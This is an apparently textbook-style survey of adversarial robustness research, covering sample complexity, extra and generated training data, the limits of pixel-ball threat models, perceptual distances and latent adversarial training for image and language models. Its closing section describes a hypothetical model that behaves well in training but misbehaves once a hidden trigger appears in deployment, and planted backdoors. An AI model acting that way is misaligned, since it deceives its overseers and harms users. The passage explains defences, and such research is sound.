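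Schmidt and colleagues prove the general result for σ of the order of d^(1/4). One example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, whatever the dimension. For 99% robust accuracy, the average w needs a number of examples of the order of

ε²√d,

as long as ε is neither very small nor above 1/4. No other learning method can do much better. If n is below about ε²√d / log d, every method has an expected robust error of almost one half, no better than guessing.

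The proof of this lower bound uses a simple attack. Let z be the best estimate of θ that anyone could make from the n examples. The attacker subtracts z from every input in the positive class and adds z to every input in the negative class. Given only those n examples, both classes now follow the same distribution centred at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attack is allowed if every entry of z is at most ε. When the entries of θ themselves come from a standard normal distribution, the entries of z have a typical size of

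√(n / (σ² + n)),

which is small until n approaches σ². More examples make z larger, until the attacker can no longer cancel it within the ball. The attacker doesn't even need to know which classifier the learner chose.

Not all data have this property. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1, with a slight bias that depends on the label. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1, the rounding undoes every attack with ε below 1, and a single example is enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

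Real photographs don't follow either model, so √d can't be used to estimate how many images a network needs. But the qualitative prediction held in experiments on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images including its extra set. As Schmidt and colleagues enlarged the training set, clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did.

### Unlabelled images

The agreement term in TRADES doesn't need labels, which are often the expensive part of a dataset, so unlabelled images can enlarge the training set. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) both applied this idea. In the simplest version, an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images predicts labels for the others, and adversarial training then uses both sets.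 Ordinary classifiers are accurate enough that most of the predicted labels are correct.

The Gaussian example shows why this can work. A classifier built from one labelled example is right 99.7% of the time. If it labels 15 more examples, there is about a 95% chance that all 15 labels are correct. If they are, averaging all 16 examples gives about 99% robust accuracy, the same as 16 labelled examples would. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) describes a 2019 result of this kind, in which unlabelled data allow high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary learning needs.

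Rice and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional images from TinyImages, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 came. The best robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. The method was the only remedy in their study that clearly improved on early stopping. It still needed early stopping, because robust accuracy varied widely between epochs late in training and averaged only 52.9%. A copy of the RobustBench ranking on Carlini's website lists the WideResNet-28-10 of Carmon and colleagues with 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy.

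### Generated images

A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in steps. It can generate as many new training images as computing power allows. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used one to train networks with roughly four generated images for every real one. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way reached 67.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That is almost eight points above Carmon and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture, although differences in training may account for part of the gain.

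Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images directly. They trained a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. They drew on 50 million generated images and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 40-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
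| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The network trained only on generated images did almost as well as the one trained on the best mixture. The diffusion model had learned from the CIFAR-10 training set, so its output contained no information from new photographs. It added a huge number of plausible images at which to enforce consistency. The improvement suggests that the original 50,000 images contain more information about robustness than adversarial training can extract from them directly. Clean accuracy also rose by 17 points, so a shortage of training images caused part of the drop in accuracy that had seemed to come from making networks robust. Other architectures may gain less, however, because vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data.

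With enough generated images, longer training stopped being harmful. Wu, Song and colleagues always tested the final version of the network, without early stopping. Training the same transformer for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%. A larger transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

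That larger transformer, ViT-L/2, has about 300 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, its accuracy is 74.97%, just below the 75.28% of the CIFAR-10 leader in Bunzel's July 2026 survey. The leader is a WideResNet-94-16, with 94 layers and 16 times the standard width, and its developers made its internal features sparser after training. For about 21 of every 100 test images, an attack changes the transformer's answer from right to wrong. More data may not close this gap completely, since Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) attributed part of it, in a scaling study, to attacked images that people also misread.

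Small networks trained without extra images have improved much less. The ResNet-18 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reached 50.45% under the same attack in November 2026, a record for methods that use little computation. Much of the gap between 50% and 75% therefore seems to come from larger networks, more images and longer training rather than from better ways of enforcing consistency in each ball.

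On ImageNet, researchers conventionally use a smaller ball, with ε = 4/255. The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's survey, a transformer called Swin-L with about 200 million parameters, has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) had already reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% with a transformer of about a billion parameters and about a billion web images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack with the help of generated images. Overfitting reappeared even at that scale, this time after the training loss began to oscillate, and limiting it required additional measures.

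## Is a small ball around an input the right neighbourhood?

Consistency within a ball around an input can serve as a proxy for robustness only if the right answer is the same throughout the ball and real attacks stay inside it. A ball that is too large includes inputs with a different right answer, and one that is too small or the wrong shape leaves out some real attacks.

MNIST has both problems, because any ℓ∞ ball large enough to include a harmless shift of a digit also includes images of other digits. Moving a digit two pixels to the left turns some black pixels white, so the moved digit is at an ℓ∞ distance of about 1 from the original, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. Much smaller balls can also include other digits, since a person can often turn one digit into another without changing any pixel by more than 0.4.

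### Networks that ignore real changes

A network is excessively invariant if it gives the same answer when the right answer changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a classifier that can run backwards. It turns a photograph into a list of as many numbers as the photograph has pixel values, and 1,000 of those numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes. They took the scores from one photograph and all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. They produced the same effect in ResNet-152, a conventional network, using a gradient search.

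They blame the cross-entropy loss, which does not reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to predict the label. In one test, they added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that indicated its class. A conventional network made no errors on the training digits. When the test digits lacked the pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of them.

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on the size of a change, so their pictures don't count against a network that is meant to be consistent only inside a ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such pictures within the ball. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original as far as ε permitted. One of the researchers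 also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An image counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

| Largest change to a pixel | Method | Images given a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The robust networks mostly kept the original label. At a radius of 0.3, on the images that most people now read as a different digit, an undefended network matched the human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never matched it.

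One classifier in the study was proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly throughout a ball of radius 0.4. On the 100 images the program had altered at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, and for many of these images the label should have changed.

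These results also weaken the argument from separated classes. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart. But people read the altered digits as another class, even though each lies within 0.3 or 0.4 of a test digit. The gap exists in the dataset, whose digits are all centred, straightened and high in contrast, but not among all the images a person can read.

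That gap also explains how a network can be too consistent and still score well on the test set, which contains no digits like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps identify an 8 in MNIST. A change of 0.4 can't push a pure black or pure white pixel across that threshold, so the count is very robust. But the count also leaves out a grey stroke of brightness 0.4, which a person sees easily. The rounding layer that Schmidt and colleagues found so helpful on MNIST erases the same stroke.

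Training for a larger radius made networks agree with people less often. Networks trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended network on images altered by 0.3 or more, even though robustness hardly extends past the training radius. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that networks trained for robustness in a ball were more vulnerable to such images than undefended networks were. Adding rotations and shifts to the training attack helped, but networks trained this way at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

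For colour photographs, the usual balls are much smaller, but not far below the size at which changes can affect what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Some defences have aimed for consistency at 32/255.

### How much of the CIFAR-10 gap comes from the ball?

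The standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 looks safe by comparison. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) first studied how much adversarial training could improve with more computation, then tested whether that radius is safe.

They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

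L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In this scaling law, unlike most, B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are, so it can predict the result of training on perfectly realistic ones.

The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between the number of parameters, N, and the number of training images, D. With realistic images, N should grow roughly as the 0.48 power of computation and D as the 0.52 power, so with ten times the computation, the best network has about three times the parameters and trains on slightly more than three times the images. By this measure, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters,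 trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, a record at the time.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. These predictions extend the curve to roughly a billion times the computation of the study's largest training run, so they are much less certain than the advice about network size.

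To find out why there might be a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked images and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked ones. The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and each did much better on the originals. Assuming they would have classified all the remaining test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

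Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the labellers and the network chose the same wrong class. The rest showed nothing clear. So on CIFAR-10, the standard ball contains images whose right answer has changed or disappeared. Preliminary tests suggested that attacks used during training can also create such images.

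The study was small, and its labellers knew what it was about. The 90.46% also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack searched for images that would fool the network, not the people. An attack on an undefended network would probably have produced fewer invalid images, since other research has found that images made to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too.

Invalid images account for 28% of the network's errors under attack. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. So most of the gap between networks and people remains on images that people can still recognise.

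### Harmless changes outside the ball

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks against changes that their training had not included. They wrote 19 attacks that add snow, overlay wood grain or coloured polygons, warp the picture, or make it look pixelated. Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and PGD searches for the most damaging ones. A study with human labellers checked that the pictures kept their meaning. The last column gives the average accuracy on ImageNet under eight of these attacks:

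| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in an ℓ∞ ball of 4/255 | Accuracy under unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ2 ball of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Adversarial, ℓ∞ ball of 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |

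Consistency in a ball carries over only a little to other changes. A modern network with no robustness in the ball beat both adversarially trained ResNets. The two ConvNeXt networks had similar averages but different strengths. One attack alters the compressed form of the image, which spreads small changes across the picture. Under this attack, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt was 39.0% accurate and the other was 0.0% accurate. Under the coloured polygons, the adversarially trained one was 2.5% accurate and the other 16.1%.

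Training on a larger ball can make a network less robust to other kinds of attack, even as it becomes more robust to the kind it was trained against. In an earlier version of the same work, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and scored their robustness relative to networks trained against each attack. As the ℓ∞ training radius rose from 0 to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the average score against six other attacks rose from 14.0 to 42.3. At a radius of 32 it had dropped to 31.8, although the score against ℓ∞ attacks had risen from 72.1 to 88.1.

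### Measuring distance as people see it

If pixel distances are a poor guide to what people notice, a better measure might give a better neighbourhood. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used one called LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a trained network:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list of activations, rescaled so that each layer counts equally. To check it, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at several strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS distance.

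Perceptual adversarial training replaces the ℓ∞ ball with all images within a given LPIPS distance. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on the 100-class subset of ImageNet against ℓ∞, ℓ2, compression, warping and recolouring attacks, with strengths set so that people noticed them about equally often. An image counted in the fifth column below only if the network withstood all five:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | Warping attack | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
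|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ ball | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 ball | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The network trained with LPIPS withstood all five attacks on nearly three times as many images as the next best network, although it had not trained on any of those attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by showing that equally noticeable attacks lie at similar LPIPS distances from the original image but at very different pixel distances. A single LPIPS radius can therefore cover them all, whereas an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball would have to be huge.

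The method is far from a solution, since a search through its own kind of neighbourhood left the network with almost no accuracy, as the last column shows. Kaufmann and colleagues also found a smaller benefit on their wider set of attacks, where perceptual training scored 26.2% and the best training with a pixel ball scored 22.6%. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that a strong attack limited by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes, reduced both the perceptual network and one trained with an ℓ2 ball to 0% accuracy. The perturbations found with LPIPS also resembled ordinary ℓ2 perturbations, which may explain why the two networks had similar weaknesses.

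LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can look for images that it wrongly places close together. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduces a version that is harder to fool. Perceptually trained networks were highly vulnerable to attacks limited by this version.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always puts two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

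*Position* (2024), a position paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that most research on unforeseen attacks still deals with changes too small to notice, and that broader robustness tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. One method that resisted three kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 classified only 69.95% of unaltered images correctly.

### On and off the data manifold

Another approach defines the neighbourhood by how the data vary. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* illustrates this with a synthetic dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Each image has 784 pixels, but for a given letter and font, six numbers for position, size, slant and rotation determine all of them. As those six numbers vary, the images trace out a six-dimensional surface, called a data manifold, in a space of 784 dimensions. The manifold view assumes that photographs also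 lie on or near such a surface, though nobody can write down its formula.

A ball around an image of a letter extends in all 784 dimensions, and nearly all of them lead off the manifold. The researchers made ordinary adversarial examples with ε = 0.3 and looked for the closest point on the manifold to each. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

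An attack can instead stay on the manifold by changing the numbers that generate the image:

max over ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of ℓ(f(dec(z + ζ)), y).

Here dec turns a list of numbers into an image, z is the list that produces the original image, and ζ is the change to that list. For real handwriting and pictures of clothing, the researchers trained a separate generator for each class as dec. The altered images differed from the originals in meaningful ways, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

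The researchers trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The two measures followed each other closely for letters and handwriting, less so for clothing. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so resisting it is much the same as classifying new images well. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often with more training images as with fewer, unless the classifier had adversarial training.

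Training on on-manifold examples improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially when there were few training images. Ordinary adversarial training is harder because the network must learn to ignore static-like patterns as well as tell the classes apart. On the synthetic letters, it needed about one and a half to two times as many images as training without adversarial examples to reach the same accuracy.

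These experiments used small, simple pictures, and the generators worked poorly for faces. But the results suggest that consistency along the manifold helps with ordinary inputs, while consistency in a pixel ball mostly protects against inputs that would never occur by chance. An attacker has no reason to stay on the manifold, so a defence still needs consistency in the pixel ball.

Even then, the network's behaviour farther from the data may still be strange. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network assigned the image to a chosen class with a probability above 0.9. They measured how many dimensions these images spread across. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the images for each class filled between about 1,400 and 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions, and all of them looked like static. For the most robust of 18 networks,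 the average was about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in the most robust networks, and only for classes with relatively few dimensions. More robust networks come closer to the natural range, but comparing trained networks can't show whether fewer dimensions cause robustness or result from it.

### The ball as a minimal test

Defenders of the small ball accept many of these criticisms but reply that it is a minimal test, and that passing it is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes this argument.

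The reply holds for an image as long as ε is smaller than the smallest perturbation that changes its true class, because any change in the classifier's label inside the ball is then a mistake. This seems true of most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, though Bartoldson and colleagues found exceptions for at least a few in every hundred. On MNIST, the condition fails for about a fifth of digits at 0.3 and for most at 0.4, and a perfect classifier would fail the test on those digits.

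Whether passing the test is necessary also depends on the goal. If the goal is to resist every change that people can't see, the reply is sound. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all images vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack were also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack, as one would expect if the ℓ2 ball lies almost entirely inside the set of invisible changes. If the goal is to withstand some other attack, such as warping or coloured polygons, a network doesn't need to pass. The ordinary ConvNeXt network had no robustness in the ball, but it withstood both attacks more often than the adversarially trained one.

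The reply also does not justify training on the ball alone. A network can improve on a necessary test by becoming worse at things the test leaves out, as Kang and colleagues found when they enlarged the training radius. Casper and colleagues later found that training on input perturbations can also weaken a model against other attacks.

### Where one word reverses the meaning

A small enough ball around an image contains few changes of meaning, but no radius is safe in this way for text. Suppose the distance between two sentences is the number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. "These tablets are safe for children" is then at a distance of 1 from "These tablets are not safe for children", which means the opposite, and at a distance of 7 from "Kids can take this medicine without risk", which means nearly the same but shares no words with it. A ball large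 enough to contain the paraphrase also contains every sentence of up to seven words, on any subject.

Tramèr and colleagues mention a study that asked people to reverse the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible. A model that gave the same answer throughout even the smallest ball of word edits would get many of those documents wrong. A useful neighbourhood for language has to be defined by meaning instead of wording, and a model's hidden activations are one place to look for a measure of meaning.

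## Why move the neighbourhood into the hidden layers?

The idea of perturbing hidden activations dates from the discovery of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer. Each pool held altered versions of that layer's output, which they used to train all the layers above it. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% when they only penalised large weights and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. These error rates are for unaltered digits, so they don't show how well the network resisted attack. The researchers saw improvements only when they generated adversarial examples for each layer's outputs, and those for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input or the lower layers.

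Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) tried the idea on much deeper networks in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*. Because searching for a separate perturbation at every layer would have been slow, they saved the signs of the loss gradients at each layer from one batch of images, scaled them down, and added them to the activations of the next batch. On CIFAR-10, without the usual flips and crops, their baseline network was 89.4% accurate. Perturbing only the earliest layers raised this to 89.5%, and perturbing deeper layers as well raised it to 91.3%.

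They also compared these borrowed gradients with ordinary single-step perturbations, applied either to the input or to the hidden layers. The last two columns give accuracy under a single-step attack on the input:

| Perturbations during training | Unaltered images | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 67.5% | 34.7% |
| Input, single step | 88.7% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
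| Hidden layers, single step | 90.9% | 87.8% | 69.9% |
| Hidden layers, borrowed gradients | 91.2% | 88.0% | 68.4% |

Perturbing the hidden layers helped most on unaltered images and against the weakest attack, while perturbing the input helped most against the strongest attack. A many-step attack would probably have lowered all the figures measured under attack.

### Perturbing words

Text gives a more basic reason to perturb hidden activations, because nobody can change a word by 0.01. A language model's first layer turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that a gradient search can change by any amount. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) perturbed these embeddings while training a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The error rate fell from 7.39% to 6.21% with adversarial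 training, and to 5.91% with virtual adversarial training, which also used unlabelled reviews. Random perturbations gave 7.20% without the unlabelled reviews and 6.78% with them.

A perturbed embedding generally matches no word, so an attacker who can only type cannot produce it. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed the method only to improve accuracy and said they no longer intended it as a defence.

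*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reduced the method's computation enough for use on larger language models. Its search takes several gradient steps, and it combines the weight gradients from all of them in a single update. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it raised one model's average score from 78.3 to 79.4 and a stronger model's from 88.5 to 88.8. The method is still in use, although *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that a consistency penalty requiring less computation gave the same score on a reasoning task.

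Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because the first can make changes that no edit can. This is true if the perturbation can be any size. But they keep it small to preserve the sentence's meaning, and a small ball around one word's embedding may not contain any other word's embedding. Replacing one word with another can then produce an embedding outside the ball.

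### What a latent ball covers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea at any hidden layer. Split a network into its lower layers h and its upper layers g, so that the output is g(h(x)). As Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, set it out, ordinary adversarial training and LAT differ only in where they add the perturbation:

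- Input: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(h(x + δ)), y)
- Latent: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), y)

Suppose the lower layers have a Lipschitz constant of K within the input ball. Moving the input by at most ε then moves the activations by at most Kε. If the latent radius r is at least Kε, the latent ball contains the activations of every input in the input ball, so the worst loss in the latent ball is at least as high as the worst loss in the input ball. A network that is consistent throughout the latent ball is therefore also consistent throughout the input ball. With K = 5 and ε = 0.03, a latent radius of 0.15 is enough.

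The latent ball also contains activations that no input can produce. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the lower layers turn it into the pair (3x, 4x). Their Lipschitz constant is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so as x moves by up to 0.03 either way, the pair moves along a straight line 0.30 long. The latent ball is a disc of radius 0.15 around the middle of that line, and almost all of the disc lies off the line.

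Now suppose the upper layers turn a pair (a, b) into the margin

2 + 20 × (0.8a − 0.6b).

For every real input, 0.8 × 3x cancels 0.6 × 4x, so the margin is 2 and no attack on the input can succeed. But in the latent ball, the margin can fall by 20 × 0.15 = 3, to −1. LAT would train the network to remove a weakness that no input can trigger.

In mathematical terms, the latent problem is a relaxation of the original one because it drops the requirement that an actual input produce the activations. A network can therefore be robust to perturbations of its input but vulnerable to perturbations of its hidden layers. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that small perturbations of the hidden layers easily fooled image classifiers that had been adversarially trained on their inputs.

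The extra strictness could waste some of the network's capacity, but Casper and colleagues see it as the main benefit. Activations that no input in the ball can produce might still come from an input far outside it, such as a new kind of attack or the trigger of a planted backdoor (also called a trojan). They do not expect a real attacker to have access to the activations, but they hope that training against such activations will also protect against harmful inputs that nobody has thought of.

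The guarantee for the input ball depends on choosing a large enough latent radius r, which is hard in a deep network. The bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet multiply to 27.5 over its first two layers and to about 15,900 over its first five. By those bounds, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.03 at the input needs a latent radius of 0.83 after two layers and 476 after five. The radius actually needed is probably far smaller, but choosing one by trial and error gives no guarantee.

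The size of a latent ball also has no fixed meaning. In many networks, multiplying a layer's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every answer unchanged but makes a latent perturbation of a given size only a tenth as damaging. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their word embeddings to a standard size so that training could not weaken the perturbations just by enlarging the embeddings. Casper and colleagues add that neurons, unlike the pixels of an image, differ in how widely their activations vary. They tried scaling perturbations to this variation but found no clear difference in results. They also kept perturbed activations within the range seen in the current batch, to reduce the risk of training on irrelevant states.

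### Does latent distance track meaning?

The argument about balls holds for any lower layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, even layers that scramble the input. It doesn't require nearby activations to have similar meanings. But something like that separate assumption must hold in a language model for a latent ball to contain paraphrases and exclude sentences with the opposite meaning.

Embeddings alone don't justify treating nearby points alike, because words with opposite meanings can be close together. Before adversarial training, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good" in the film-review classifier of Miyato and colleagues. The two words fit into the same sentences, so a model trained to predict text gives them similar embeddings. After adversarial training, "bad" was only the 19th-closest, so a small change to an embedding was less likely to reverse a review's meaning.

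Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, studied distances deeper inside a model. They ran 100 requests, each with ten human-checked paraphrases, through Llama-2-13b-chat. They treated the activations for each prompt's last token, after layer 20 of 40, as that prompt's position. A second model scored the quality of the answers.

The paraphrase that produced the worst answer lay farther from the original in latent space, on average, than two paraphrases of the same request lay from each other. Larger distances also tended to go with larger losses of quality, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Latent distance therefore doesn't measure meaning alone, and it reflects, to a modest degree, how differently the model will respond to two prompts that mean the same thing. The study did not measure distances between prompts with different meanings, so its results don't establish whether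 paraphrases lie closer to each other than to other requests.

Fu and Barez used this finding to design a training method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP). LAT fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the one that does the most damage. LAP reverses the two: it looks for the largest perturbation that leaves the loss on the correct answer almost unchanged,

max over δ of ‖δ‖, subject to |ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), y) − ℓ(g(h(x)), y)| ≤ ε,

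where ε now limits the change in loss. The search uses a weight λ that grows when the perturbation breaks the limit and shrinks when it doesn't. Training then lowers the loss with the perturbation in place.

Fu and Barez limit the loss as a proxy for limiting changes in meaning, reasoning that a paraphrase should not make the right answer much less likely. But a perturbation can leave that answer just as likely without corresponding to a paraphrase, or to any sentence. In their runs, the perturbations also grew steadily whether the limit was tight or loose, so the limit did little to control their size.

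They then tested three models. The win rate below is the estimated probability that a judge model prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4:

| Model | Training | Original wording | Average paraphrase | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 15.06% | 15.39% | 1.44% |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 10.97% | 14.98% | 2.04% |
| Llama-3-8B | LAP | 12.56% | 15.48% | 1.99% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 7.85% | 12.62% | 0.01% |
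| Mistral-7B | LAT | 11.02% | 12.06% | 1.38% |
| Mistral-7B | LAP | 11.05% | 14.05% | 1.59% |
| Llama-2-13B | Ordinary | 12.47% | 13.24% | 0.04% |
| Llama-2-13B | LAT | 10.01% | 13.81% | 2.50% |
| Llama-2-13B | LAP | 13.31% | 14.08% | 4.01% |

LAP slightly improved the worst-case win rate for all three models, but on Llama-3-8B plain LAT did just as well without any stand-in for meaning. Training Llama-3-8B to give matching answers to written paraphrases did better still, at 3.09%. These differences may be smaller than the variation between experiments, since a separate comparison in the same paper gives LAP on Llama-3-8B a worst-case win rate of 4.98%. The results weakly support the idea that a latent neighbourhood can stand in for a set of paraphrases.

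### Failures that no known input triggers

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a different reason for turning to hidden activations. They worried that a model might behave well throughout training but badly in use, once it detects some sign that training is over. Adversarial training can fix this only if its search finds an input that triggers the bad behaviour, and such an input may be impossible to construct.

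Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody knows. The model can recognise the factors with one multiplication, but finding them is far beyond any known method, so no search over inputs will expose the model during training. Someone may still publish the factors years later, while the model is in use. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, points out that the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. A model could also misbehave only when it sees a date later than its training data.

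Christiano's solution was to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a kind of input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing one. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs of that kind. Christiano set two conditions. It must still be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on every description the adversary may give, and the adversary must be able to easily find a description on which the model would misbehave, if there is one. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass.

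Hubinger proposed allowing any description of inputs but giving it less weight if inputs that fit it are unlikely to occur in use. The overseer still has to predict what the model would do with an input that nobody can give the model. Hubinger concluded that the approach depends on tools for understanding a model's internal workings.

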